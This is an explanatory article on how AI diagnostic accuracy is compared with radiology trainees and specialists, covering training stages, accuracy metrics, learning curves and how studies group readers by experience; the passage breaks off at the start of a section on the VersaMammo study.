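# Comparing AI Diagnostic Accuracy with Radiologists in Training and in Practice

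## What is being compared: trainees, specialists and AI systems

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Machine-learning software can now interpret many of the same images. Researchers test it by giving one set of images to both the software and a group of doctors and comparing how often each is right. The public usually hears the result as a ranking, such as "beat trainees" or "matched specialists". The meaning of that ranking depends on who the doctors were, what they had to read and how the researchers scored them.

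In this field, a reader is any person or AI system that interprets an image and gives a diagnosis or a finding. A trainee, or resident, is a doctor training in radiology who has not yet qualified as a specialist.

### What a radiologist does with a scan

A radiologist advises other doctors on which examination would answer their question about a patient, interprets the images, writes a report, and recommends further imaging or treatment when the findings warrant it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Specialty Training Curriculum* (2021), which sets out training in the United Kingdom, also includes image-guided procedures, such as biopsies, and meetings where several specialties decide together how to treat a patient.

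Comparisons with AI mostly test how well doctors interpret images, often with less information than they would have in practice, where a radiologist can look up the patient's history, earlier scans and laboratory results. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), points out that many studies withhold all of that and show only the images, with or without the AI output. The human score in such a study can therefore be lower than the same doctor would achieve at work.

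### From medical graduate to subspecialist

In the United States, a medical graduate spends a year in direct patient care, in a field such as internal medicine or surgery, and then four years in radiology residency, numbered R1 to R4. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME, 2026) requires programmes to have at least 7,000 examinations a year for each resident. Residents may not interpret examinations without direct supervision until they have completed 12 months of radiology rotations. From the second year they should also work nights and weekends on call, with a faculty member available. Residents take on more responsibility each year, but a programme may give a strong resident more independence early and a slower one more time.

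The same rules keep residents' training broad by limiting them to 16 months in any single practice domain. The minimum for breast imaging is 12 weeks, so a mammogram study that recruits final-year residents may include people with three months of rotations in the subject.

A board-certified radiologist has passed the American Board of Radiology's two national examinations. The Radiological Society of North America describes the core examination as covering foundational diagnostic knowledge and the certifying examination as covering clinical judgement and decision-making. For residents graduating from 2014 on, the certifying examination came 15 months after the end of residency, according to the FDA's *Residency Letter for Residency Graduates of 2014 or Later*. A doctor could finish training and read mammograms independently for more than a year without being board-certified, so many American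 studies contain practising radiologists who fit neither "trainee" nor "board-certified". Anderson, Morgan and Wagner (2025), in *DR Oral Certifying Exam Timing Changes to Start in 2028*, announced on the Board's behalf that residents finishing in 2028 will be able to take the certifying examination, by then an oral one, in June of their fourth year.

After residency, a radiologist can do a fellowship, often a year or two of training in one area such as brain or breast imaging. A subspecialist is a radiologist who has done a fellowship or who works mainly in one area.

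Training in other countries has the same broad stages but differs in length and in how it ends. Neri, Fanni and Cioni (2026) found in *Radiology residency across Europe* that programmes last between 3.5 and 6 years, with a median of five.

| Country | Years of radiology training | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4, after a clinical year | Core and certifying examinations |
| United Kingdom | 5 | Royal College examinations and progress reviews |
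| Germany | 5 | One oral examination before the regional medical chamber |
| Austria | 6 | Specialist examination |
| Italy | 4 | Defence of a thesis |
| Spain | 4 | Completed residency portfolio |

India's National Board of Examination runs a three-year course, or two years for doctors who already hold a radiology diploma. A third-year resident on the three-year course is about to qualify, while a third-year resident in Austria is halfway through training. The term "subspecialist" is just as loose. Neri and colleagues count 25 European countries that officially recognised at least one radiology subspecialty in 2023. Greece recognised only interventional radiology (treatment guided by imaging), while Switzerland, Finland and Slovenia recognised ten to twelve fields. In other countries, "subspecialist" can describe a job rather than a qualification.

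### Scoring a reader on 100 scans

To score a trainee, specialist or AI system on a set of scans, researchers need a reference standard, which is the answer they treat as correct for each scan. It may come from pathology (a biopsy, for instance), from following the patient over time, or from a panel of experts.

Reader A calls 18 of the 20 diseased scans positive, and 10 of the 80 healthy ones. Reader B is more reluctant, and calls 10 of the diseased scans and 2 of the healthy ones positive.

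Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive. It is 90% (18 of 20) for Reader A and 50% (10 of 20) for Reader B. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader calls negative, which is 87.5% (70 of 80) for A and 97.5% (78 of 80) for B. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a reader gets right, and it is 88% for both. But A misses 2 diseased cases and raises 10 false alarms, while B misses 10 and raises 2. Accuracy can also be high for a reader who detects no disease, since calling every scan healthy would be 80% accurate here.

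A reader's sensitivity and specificity together are called an operating point. It depends on how well the reader can tell diseased scans from healthy ones and on the reader's threshold, which is how suspicious a scan has to look before the reader calls it positive. The threshold is explicit with an AI system, because the system usually gives each scan a score and somebody has to decide which scores count as positive. Suppose a system rates the same 100 scans from 1 (almost certainly healthy) to 5 (almost certainly diseased).

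| Ratings that count as positive | Diseased scans called positive (of 20) | Healthy scans called positive (of 80) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 97.5% | 88% |
| 4 or 5 | 16 | 6 | 80% | 92.5% | 90% |
| 3 to 5 | 18 | 10 | 90% | 87.5% | 88% |
| 2 to 5 | 20 | 40 | 100% | 50% | 60% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins these operating points. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that the curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity), and that each point represents a different threshold applied to the same patients. Both doctors fall on the system's curve, Reader B at the strictest threshold and Reader A at the third. These numbers therefore give no evidence that the doctors and the system differ in their ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, and they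 may differ only in caution. Yet a researcher can report that the system beat both doctors on accuracy, 90% to 88%, by counting ratings of 4 and 5 as positive, or that it lost badly by counting everything from 2 up.

The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It runs from 0.5, for a test that carries no diagnostic information, to 1 for a perfect one. It equals the proportion of all possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy scan in which the diseased scan has the higher rating, with ties counting half. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs, and the diseased scan has the higher rating in 1,500 of them, so the AUC is 1,500/1,600, or about 0.94.

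Another weakness of accuracy is that it can change with the proportion of diseased cases, and researchers often build test sets with far more disease than a clinic sees. Petrick and colleagues note that sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same when only that proportion changes. If 1 patient in 100 had the disease instead of 20, Reader A's accuracy would still be about 88%, but Reader B's would rise to 97% while Reader B continued to miss half of the sick patients.

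### Reader studies and AI systems

In a reader study, also called a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several readers interpret the same cases for a stated clinical task and give answers that researchers can score, such as a rating of how likely a disease is. With suitable statistics, the results can apply beyond the doctors and patients who took part, provided that both are representative of the wider groups.

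These studies test AI systems in two ways. In standalone testing, the system reads the images alone and researchers score its output against the reference standard. This is mostly computation, so it can cover thousands of cases. In assisted reading, a person interprets the images with the system's output in view, and the usual design compares performance on the same task with and without that help. The FDA generally requires assisted-reading tests when a clinician has to use or interpret the device's output.

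A claim that a system "beats trainees" is about how well the system reads on its own, whereas an assisted study measures how much doctors improve when they use it. Petrick and colleagues explain that designers of assisted studies often accept artificial conditions, such as extra diseased cases, to detect that improvement rather than measure how well doctors perform in ordinary practice. The unassisted doctors' results in such a study are therefore not meant to serve as a benchmark for human performance.

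The AI systems are of two broad kinds. A single-task system does one job on one kind of scan. FDA product types include software that highlights possible nodules on chest X-rays and software that moves urgent scans up the queue. Such a system gives a score or a mark for its one target, so researchers can draw its ROC curve. A general-purpose model accepts all kinds of images and text and was not built for radiology alone. Examples are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. When asked about a scan, it typically names a disease. A name has no threshold to vary, so researchers report how many diagnoses were right. This "accuracy" differs from the one in the 100-scan example because the reader has to pick one disease from hundreds, and a test set made up entirely of diseased cases can't be used to measure false alarms on healthy people.

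### The place on the learning curve

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models, four trainees and four board-certified radiologists on difficult cases to find where AI systems "fall within the human learning curve", the relation between accuracy and the amount of training or practice. This question is more useful than whether AI is better than doctors, because it allows for an answer such as "about as good as a second-year resident". But it assumes that a single position on a human scale describes a system adequately. Readers A and B show how that assumption can fail even among people, and an AI system with the same average score as a second-year resident may make different mistakes.

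Whether an AI system reads like a trainee or a specialist affects several decisions, including how much supervision it needs. Hospitals already tie a resident's independence to their stage of training, and by the same logic, a system that reads like a first-year resident would need a radiologist to check every case. But stage of training is not enough even for residents, because ACGME also requires programmes to assess and document their competence before they take on independent responsibilities.

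Many European breast-screening programmes have two people interpret each mammogram. A system that replaced the second reader would have to be compared with that reader, above all on the cancers that the first reader misses. Autonomous use, in which no doctor looks at the scan, is the most demanding use, and the system would have to be compared with whoever would otherwise have read the scan. At night in a teaching hospital that may well be a resident, so matching trainees can be a meaningful standard overnight but too low for scans read the next morning. Datta and colleagues judged the models of August 2025 unfit for autonomous use in complex diagnosis and called for mandatory expert oversight.

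Public claims seldom include this much detail. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) cites a Business Insider headline about a study outside imaging, "Microsoft AI diagnosed cases more accurately than doctors in study". For others to check this claim, it would have to specify the doctors, the cases and the measure of accuracy. "Doctors" could mean residents, generalists or subspecialists, and "cases" could mean those seen in an ordinary week at a clinic or a collection of rare ones. "More accurately" could refer to AUC, sensitivity at one threshold or the share of correct diagnoses.

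In 2020, researchers warned in a systematic review in The BMJ that many studies claiming AI equalled or beat experts at reading medical images were of poor quality and arguably exaggerated, according to Healthcare in Europe's *AI outperforming doctors*. Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors*, still found that such claims "often lack specificity, contextualization, and empirical grounding". Their guidance is for authors, journal editors and peer reviewers, and is meant to supplement existing reporting rules for machine learning in healthcare.

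Existing reporting guidelines already cover much of what a reader needs to assess a claim comparing AI with radiologists. STARD 2015 is a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, studies that follow it report the intended use of the test, the reference standard, the cut-off for a positive result, whether the people reading the test were masked to other information, and confidence intervals for every estimate. *STARD 2015*, the paper explaining the checklist, warns that a study without a specific hypothesis may invite "spin" in its conclusions. STARD-AI, a later extension, adds items such as the origin of the data and testing on outside data. QUADAS-C, a 2021 tool for judging finished comparisons, covers model against clinician as well as assisted against unassisted reading. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial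 Imaging* lists what QUADAS-C adds to an ordinary quality check, including whether both sides read the same cases or were randomly assigned cases, and whether those interpreting one test were blind to the results of the other.

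## How human accuracy changes with training and practice

Comparing an AI system to a second-year resident requires knowing how accurate residents are at each stage of training. When learners practise on a few hundred cases and see the right answer after each one, their accuracy usually climbs quickly and then levels off. Retrospective studies of practising radiologists with different amounts of experience find smaller differences, some of which come from a change in the threshold for calling a case abnormal rather than from greater skill.

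### Formulas for a learning curve

Learners tend to gain most from their early cases and less from each later one. Several formulas describe this pattern. In the table, A is accuracy and n is the amount of practice.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | A = a × n^b | a: accuracy after the first unit of practice; b: how strongly accuracy grows with practice |
| Exponential approach to a ceiling | A = C − (C − S) × e^(−n/k) | S: accuracy at the start; C: the ceiling; k: the practice that closes 63% of the gap between them |
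| Thurstone curve | A = S + (C − S) × n/(n + h) | S and C as above; h: the practice that closes half of the gap |
| Logistic | A = 1/(1 + e^(−(c + g × n))) | c: the log-odds of a right answer at the start; g: the rise in log-odds with each case |

Under the power law, each doubling of practice multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so the gain per case shrinks but never reaches zero. The exponential and Thurstone curves level off at a ceiling, and the exponential curve gets close to it sooner. The logistic curve gives the probability that a single answer is right, so researchers can fit it to a string of right and wrong answers without grouping them into blocks. It is S-shaped for a learner who starts with a low chance of success, and it rises toward 100% unless researchers add a lower ceiling.

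Pusic, Boutis and colleagues (2016), in *A primer on the statistical modelling of learning curves*, fitted several of these curves to the same data. Twenty medical students and 18 residents or fellows (mostly in paediatric emergency medicine) each read 234 X-rays of children's ankles and saw the answer after every one. The researchers divided the X-rays into 13 blocks of 18. For the residents and fellows, the power law had a = 0.586 and b = 0.116, which gives 0.586 × 13^0.116 = 0.79 after all 13 blocks. The Thurstone curve had a start of 0.467, a ceiling of 0.837 and h = 2.5 blocks, or 45 X-rays, which gives 0.467 + 0.370 × 13/15.5 = 0.78 at the same point.

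| X-rays read | Power law | Thurstone curve |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 59% | 57% |
| 90 | 71% | 71% |
| 234 (end of the exercise) | 79% | 78% |
| 1,800 (extrapolated) | 100% | 83% |

The two curves agree to within two percentage points over the range of the data but diverge widely beyond it. A few hundred practice cases are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the same people would be after years of work. The ceiling also depends on the learners. The fitted ceiling was 72% for the medical students, who read the same X-rays with the same feedback.

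Few individuals follow these group averages closely. When Pusic and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's scores, practice explained 65% of the variation for one student and none for one resident. The line sloped downward for six of the 38 people. Part of this difference between people is noise, since a person's score on 20 X-rays has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

### Deciding when one learner is competent

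To decide whether a doctor can work alone, a hospital can track that doctor's results on a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a running score that rises with each mistake and falls a little with each correct answer. Kang, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergency medicine residents’ learning curve in diagnosing deep vein thrombosis*, used this method to follow four second-year residents in South Korea who were learning to find blood clots in leg veins with bedside ultrasound. Each resident had an hour of training and then did 22 or 23 scans on emergency patients. The reference standard was a specialist ultrasound examination.

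The researchers first chose an acceptable failure rate, p₀ = 10%, and an unacceptable one, p₁ = 30%. They accepted a 5% chance of failing a good performer and a 20% chance of passing a bad one. From the two failure rates comes the amount s that each correct answer takes off the score:

s = ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)] / {ln(p₁/p₀) + ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)]} = 0.251/1.350 = 0.186

Each mistake adds 1 − s, or 0.814, to the score, which is m − 0.186n after n scans with m mistakes. The two error probabilities determine the control limits, here 2.05 and −1.15. A learner whose score falls below the lower limit has shown competence, and one whose score rises above the upper limit has shown incompetence. Any score in between is undecided. A beginner needs seven correct scans in a row to cross the lower limit, while three mistakes in a row cross the upper one.

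| Resident | Scans | Mistakes | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 2 | −2.3 | Competent |
| 2 | 23 | 1 | −3.3 | Competent |
| 3 | 23 | 4 | −0.3 | Undecided |
| 4 | 22 | 4 | −0.1 | Undecided |

Kang and colleagues estimated that a typical learner needs 13 scans to reach 90% success and 18 to reach 95%. They used a model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in 1955, in which each trial moves the learner's chance of success a fixed fraction of the way towards a limit. If the limit is 100%, each trial multiplies the chance of a mistake by the same factor, which gives the exponential curve in the first table. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% takes five scans, so each scan reduces mistakes by about 13%.

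Those numbers come from four residents and 11 mistakes, and two of the four were still at about 82% accuracy when they finished. That is only slightly better than calling every leg clear, which would have been right 78% of the time because only 20 of the 91 scans showed a clot. Competence also varied by vein. On separate charts for each site, all four residents crossed the lower limit for the vein in the groin, three for the vein behind the knee, and only one for the vein in the thigh. Seven mistakes came after breaks of two to five months between scans, which suggests that some of the skill faded.

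### How many cases it takes

The largest of the case-by-case studies also has the clearest evidence that learners became better at distinguishing X-rays that show an injury from those that don't. In *Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation Among Orthopaedic Surgery Postgraduate Trainees*, Starvaggi, Bouchard and colleagues (2026) gave 115 trainees in Canada and Switzerland an online bank of 1,609 children's X-rays, sorted into six body regions. For each X-ray, the trainees decided whether it showed a fracture or dislocation, marked the place, judged how serious it was and saw the answer immediately. They aimed for 90% accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in a region, and made 64,489 readings in total.

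Average accuracy rose from 84.4% on participants' first 25 cases to 94.9% on their last 25. Sensitivity rose from 78.2% to 91.6% and specificity from 88.7% to 95.2%, so a change of threshold cannot explain the improvement. Time per case fell from 66 seconds to 19. But there was no control group, and Starvaggi and colleagues note that familiarity with the software and regression to the mean may have contributed. The stopping rule adds to the regression problem, since a lucky run could take a participant past the 90% mark and end the exercise.

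Participants reached the standard in 192 of 246 attempts, after a median of 141 cases. The median was 95 cases for the pelvis and thigh and 433 for the ankle and foot, and individuals needed from 58 to 909. Improvement did not differ significantly by year of training. Participants in their third year or later had about twice the odds of reaching the standard, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 7.5 times, which is consistent with either a large advantage or none.

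Boutis, Doria and colleagues (2026) found that radiology residents also improved with web-based practice on children's X-rays. Of the 171 high-risk injuries the residents missed, 39 were in the pelvis, the region where the future surgeons had reached 90% fastest. A learner can meet an overall standard quickly and still miss high-risk injuries.

A group's score also depends on how many of the cases are normal. In *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016), 130 people read between 50 and 234 ankle X-rays each.

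| Share read correctly | Medical students (86) | Residents and fellows (36) | Staff physicians (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays | 65% | 74% | 87% |
| Abnormal X-rays | 45% | 55% | 68% |
| All X-rays | 57% | 66% | 80% |

The learning curves for normal and abnormal X-rays had similar shapes, but accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on abnormal X-rays at every level of experience. The scoring explains some of that gap, because an abnormal X-ray counted as correct only if the reader also marked the right place. The gap was roughly twice the improvement from student to resident, so a student who read only normal X-rays would outscore a resident who read only fractures. Some normal X-rays were still among the hardest in the set, according to an analysis using item response theory, which puts the difficulty of cases and the ability of readers on one scale.

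Where a learning curve levels off can depend on the equipment as well as the reader. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-reader agreement in multimodality imaging of carotid plaque-RADS*, studied a four-category score introduced in 2024 for fatty deposits in the neck arteries. The nine readers were a beginner, an intermediate and an expert for each of ultrasound, CT and MRI. They scored images from 250 patients in five batches of 50, with feedback after each batch. The researchers measured agreement with MRI experts' scores using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

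| Reader | First batch | Last batch | Levelled off after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound beginner | 0.29 | 0.51 | 200 patients |
| Ultrasound expert | 0.49 | 0.63 | 150 patients |
| CT beginner | 0.50 | 0.66 | 150 patients |
| CT expert | 0.69 | 0.82 | 100 patients |
| MRI beginner | 0.58 | 0.75 | 150 patients |
| MRI intermediate | 0.80 | 0.90 | 100 patients |

The experts had at least ten years' experience and still improved, presumably because the scoring system was new to them too. The ultrasound expert finished below the MRI beginner because of the limits of ultrasound. When Zhang and colleagues used the ultrasound expert as the reference, the ultrasound beginner levelled off at 0.75 instead of about 0.50. Each position had only one reader, so a difference of 50 patients between two plateaus could easily be due to individual differences between the readers.

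Disagreement between experts can also limit how much improvement a study can measure. Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues (2025), in *Prostate MRI learning curves*, had ten radiology trainees and four urology residents read 200 prostate scans with immediate feedback. None had read prostate MRI before, and the urology residents had no imaging experience. The radiology trainees levelled off after 75 cases and the urology residents after 69. Their final kappa values against the reference standard were 0.61 and 0.64, compared with 0.63 between two rounds of expert reading. By that measure the learners had no room left to improve, although a reference standard based on biopsies might have shown some. Each extra year of radiology training raised the odds of a correct score by 6%, a difference that chance could explain. Training did help a little in judging whether a tumour had spread beyond the prostate,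 raising the odds of a correct judgement by 11% a year.

Simple tasks have much shorter learning curves. In *Describing the learning curve of novices*, five nurse practitioners learning to find forearm fractures with ultrasound levelled off at 90% accuracy after 15 scans. Their accuracy before that was 81%, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

### Learning curves in screening mammography

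Most evidence on practising radiologists comes from breast screening, where a radiologist recalls a woman for further tests if her mammogram looks suspicious. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium collects the results from facilities in the United States. Between 1996 and 2005, 231 radiologists in its records read 1.6 million film mammograms. Those without a fellowship in breast imaging improved most in their first three years of practice, when their odds of a false positive fell by 11% to 15% a year with no loss of sensitivity. In their first year they recalled 33 women for every cancer detected, falling to 24 with three years' experience and 19 with twenty.

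Radiologists with a breast-imaging fellowship had no learning curve and met the desirable targets in their first year, most likely because they had already done their early learning under supervision. Doctors who choose a breast fellowship may also be better at the task, or more interested in it, to begin with.

*Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* uses the same consortium's data to examine 104 established radiologists who switched from digital mammography to tomosynthesis, which builds thin slices from X-rays taken at several angles. Their recall rate fell from 10.4% to 9.4%. The number of cancers detected rose from 4.0 to 4.6 per 1,000 women, but chance could explain that rise. The odds of recall were 17% lower than before during a radiologist's first 400 tomosynthesis examinations, and 19% to 22% lower from then up to 2,000. Almost all of the gain came within those first 400, for breast specialists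 and other radiologists alike. This looks more like the effect of better images than of slow learning, although there could have been a short learning curve within the first 400 examinations.

*Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004) linked 469,512 mammograms read by 124 radiologists between 1996 and 2001 to later cancer diagnoses. Radiologists who read more than 2,000 mammograms a year had 1.89 times the odds of detecting a cancer, compared with those who read 1,000 or fewer, but 0.76 times the odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman. As a made-up example, if low-volume readers had 75% sensitivity and 92% specificity, high-volume readers would have about 85% and 90%. Radiologists with more years of experience had lower sensitivity and higher specificity.

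Both differences are like the one between Reader A and Reader B in the 100-scan example. The researchers used ROC analysis to separate the threshold from the ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. Measured this way, accuracy was not significantly associated with years of experience (P = 0.34) or annual volume (P = 0.94). They concluded that raising the minimum number of mammograms a radiologist must read was unlikely to improve performance overall.

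### Why the mammography results differ

The two large studies use similar data to address different questions. False positives fell while sensitivity held steady, which is a real improvement, and the gain was concentrated in the first three years after training. An analysis of accuracy against years of experience across a whole career would dilute that early gain, especially if few of the radiologists were new. The 2004 result is good evidence that a radiologist with 20 years' experience is not generally more accurate than one with ten, but it is weaker evidence about how accuracy changes in the first year.

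Feedback may explain why the improvement is in false positives. In the tomosynthesis data, radiologists using ordinary mammography recalled about 104 women in every 1,000 and detected 4 cancers. At those rates, someone who reads 1,000 mammograms a year has about 100 false alarms, and can learn of each within weeks if the results of the further tests come back. Missed cancers are few and may not appear for a year or more. In practice sessions, readers learn of every miss immediately, and they have many to learn from because abnormal images are common. More than two-thirds of the X-rays that Starvaggi and colleagues used had a fracture or dislocation.

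The mix of patients also affects how much a radiologist appears to improve. After the switch to tomosynthesis, the odds of recall fell by 24% to 32% for women with less dense breasts and by 10% to 14% for those with dense breasts. A radiologist who sees mostly women with less dense breasts would appear to have learned more than a colleague who sees mostly women with dense breasts. Analysts can adjust for density and age, but not for everything that leads a difficult patient to a particular doctor.

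Comparing radiologists by years of experience can also mislead, because those who do poorly at mammography, or dislike it, can stop reading mammograms. If they do, the group with 20 years' experience will look better than the group with one year even if no individual has improved. Following the same radiologists over time, as the tomosynthesis researchers did, avoids this problem.

### Which kinds of experience predict accuracy

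Years in practice are the easiest measure of experience to collect, but on their own they are a poor guide to accuracy. One of the stronger results in their favour comes from *How Does Diagnostic Accuracy Evolve with Increased Breast MRI Experience?*, which covers 11 years of screening high-risk women at one centre. With ten more years of experience, the odds that a suspicious finding was malignant or high-risk were 61% higher. That would be a rise from the centre's average of 14.4% to about 21%. But this measure leaves out missed cancers, so radiologists could produce the same result just by becoming more reluctant to call a finding suspicious.

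Whether years of experience improve accuracy may depend on how many mammograms a radiologist reads. *Reading volume affects mammography performance* (Yee, 2013) reports a test in which Mohammed Rawashdeh and colleagues at the University of Sydney gave 116 radiologists the same 60 mammograms, 20 of them with cancer. More years of experience went with worse performance among radiologists who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year, but with better performance among those who read more than 5,000. The 2004 analysis put everyone above 2,000 a year into one group, so it could have missed a benefit that begins at 5,000. The Sydney result comes from a test set, though, and scores on test sets do not always match performance in the clinic.

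There is better evidence for a benefit from regularly reading the same kind of scan. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who read mammograms routinely and the seven who did not had almost the same sensitivity, 85% and 84%, but specificity was 66% for the routine readers and 56% for the others. Because sensitivity was nearly equal, the difference in specificity reflects skill rather than a different threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal. Individual radiologists differed far more than the two groups did, with sensitivity ranging from 63% to 97% in both groups.

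Feedback on earlier readings was also associated with better results in an analysis of radiologists' characteristics (odds ratio 1.37, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.85). But feedback can make radiologists too ready to see cancer even as it teaches them where to look. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists trained on a set of mammograms with immediate feedback. Afterward, their sensitivity rose by 11.4% and they located lesions more accurately, but their specificity fell by 18.5% and their AUC by 5.4%.

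The best predictor of accuracy therefore depends on the task. When a person is learning a narrow task from scratch, such as scoring prostate MRI or finding fractures in one part of the body, the best predictor is the number of similar cases read with feedback, up to a point that falls between about 15 and 400 cases. General radiology training adds little for these tasks. For screening mammography, a breast-imaging fellowship predicts fewer false positives in the first years of independent practice, and routine reading predicts higher specificity. After those first years, neither years of experience nor annual reading volume reliably identifies the more accurate radiologist.

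## Choosing human readers and sorting them by experience

Studies that compare AI with "junior" or "senior" radiologists usually sort their readers by years of experience, and each research team chooses its own cut-offs. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI system VersaMammo with radiologists at three levels, the lowest with 1 to 5 years' experience. *Expert-level vision-language foundation model for real-world radiology and comprehensive evaluation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used "junior" for radiologists with more than five years' experience. *Deep Learning Based on Automated Breast Volume Scanner Images* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recruited juniors with two years' experience of breast ultrasound. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao,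 Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies in which readers interpreted cancer scans with and without AI, and found still other cut-offs.

| Study | Lowest group | Middle group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, mammograms | 1–5 years | 6–10 years | Over 10 years |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues, written reports | Over 5 years | None | Over 10 years |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues, breast ultrasound | 2 years | 5 years | 9 years |
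| A lung CT study in the review | Under 3 years | 3–5 years | Over 5 years |
| A prostate MRI study in the review | 1 year or less | 1–3 years | Over 3 years |
| Zhao and colleagues, their own analysis | Under 5 years | 5–9 years | 10 years or more |

A radiologist with four years' experience counts as a junior in the mammography study, but falls in the middle group in the lung CT study and the top group in the prostate MRI study. An AI system that matches the most experienced readers in one study may therefore have matched readers who would count as juniors in another.

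### Years, certificates, cases and subspecialty

For an American radiologist, "five years of experience" could be counted from the start of residency or from its end, four years later. A radiologist may also have much more experience in radiology generally than in the task being tested. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore reported two figures for each reader. Their senior readers had nine years of experience in breast ultrasound but only five with the automated scanner that produced the test images.

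Certification has a clearer meaning, at least within one country, but it groups a newly qualified radiologist with one who has practised for 30 years. Readers described as "junior" are not always trainees. All six radiologists in the VersaMammo study were board-certified, including the juniors, so a system that beat the juniors had beaten qualified radiologists. In a chest X-ray study that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the least experienced readers were second-year residents, who were still in training.

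Sorting readers by how many relevant cases they have read works best for beginners, since a third-year resident may have read thousands of scans but very few prostate MRIs. This is less useful for established radiologists, as the mammography results showed.

Sorting by subspecialty separates radiologists who regularly do a task from those who could be asked to do it. One study in the review gave two general radiologists CT scans of tumours in the nose and sinuses and asked whether the tumour had spread towards the eye, a judgement that head and neck radiologists normally make. Without AI, the two readers had a specificity of 48%, so they wrongly reported spread in about half of the patients who had none. Outperforming these readers would not show how a system compares with head and neck radiologists.

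Years of experience and subspecialty are often hard to separate. In another chest X-ray study in the review, the three thoracic radiologists had 21 to 35 years of experience and the four general radiologists had 2.5 to 9 years, so any difference between the groups could come from either factor.

Some Japanese data separate specialist status from years of experience. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, collected test results from the package inserts (official product documents for doctors) of radiology AI software approved in Japan. In the test of one chest X-ray product, ten readers first worked without the software. The three specialists scored 0.837 on a summary measure of accuracy, non-specialists with at least ten years' experience scored 0.724, and those with less than five years scored 0.756. Specialists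 did better, but among the other doctors long experience brought no advantage.

More experienced readers do not always score higher. In the test of a product that detects rib fractures on CT, five residents working without AI scored 0.799 and five specialists scored 0.765. In the test of a breast ultrasound product, six medical technologists scored 0.683, six specialists 0.625 and six junior doctors 0.584. The groups were small enough that chance could explain these results. Even so, a system with a score of 0.78 on the rib-fracture test would have outperformed the specialists but not the residents.

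### How many readers, and how much they differ

Zhao and colleagues report 2 to 18 readers per study, with a median of 5.5, although their table also lists one study with 25. Seven of the 34 studies had only two readers, and in two of those seven, the readers were one "junior" with five years' experience and one "senior" with 10 or 15 years. Studies for regulators tend to have more readers. Companies tested 12 Japanese products with doctors, using 10 to 44 readers for each product, with a median of 18.

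Liu, Zhang and colleagues sorted six radiologists into three experience groups of two, though two people with the same label can differ a great deal. All six judged the same 116 breast lesions, 54 of them malignant, with biopsy or surgery as the reference standard. The scanner builds images in three planes, and the researchers scored every reader on two planes and on all three.

| Reader | Years in breast ultrasound | Correct on two planes | Correct on three planes |
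|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70 (60%) | 76 (66%) |
| 2 | 2 | 85 (73%) | 86 (74%) |
| 3 | 5 | 102 (88%) | 106 (91%) |
| 4 | 5 | 111 (96%) | 112 (97%) |
| 5 | 9 | 106 (91%) | 111 (96%) |
| 6 | 9 | 110 (95%) | 111 (96%) |
| AI system | – | 104 (90%) | 109 (94%) |

On two planes, the two juniors differed by 15 lesions, while the averages of the middle and senior groups differed by only 1.5. Reader 4, from the middle group, did better than both seniors.

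Liu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that their system had reached the level of senior radiologists. On three planes it got 109 lesions right, two fewer than each senior and equal to the average of the two middle readers. It got three more right than Reader 3 and three fewer than Reader 4, so if the study had used only one middle reader, the choice of reader would have determined whether the system beat the middle level.

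The result for the juniors is much firmer. The system got 23 more lesions right than Reader 2, the better of the two, and regrouping the six readers would not remove that gap. But this is still evidence about only two beginners. If a researcher picks two juniors at random from a large population, there is a one in four chance that both are better than the median junior and the same chance that both are worse. With five juniors, the chance that all of them fall on the same side of the median drops from 50% to about 6%. Larger groups also let researchers estimate how much readers vary, which they need for a valid statistical test.

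### VersaMammo and the seniors

The VersaMammo study has the same structure, with two readers at each level. The six radiologists and the system sorted 500 mammograms into BI-RADS categories. BI-RADS is the standard American scale for breast images and runs from normal through benign to highly suspicious.

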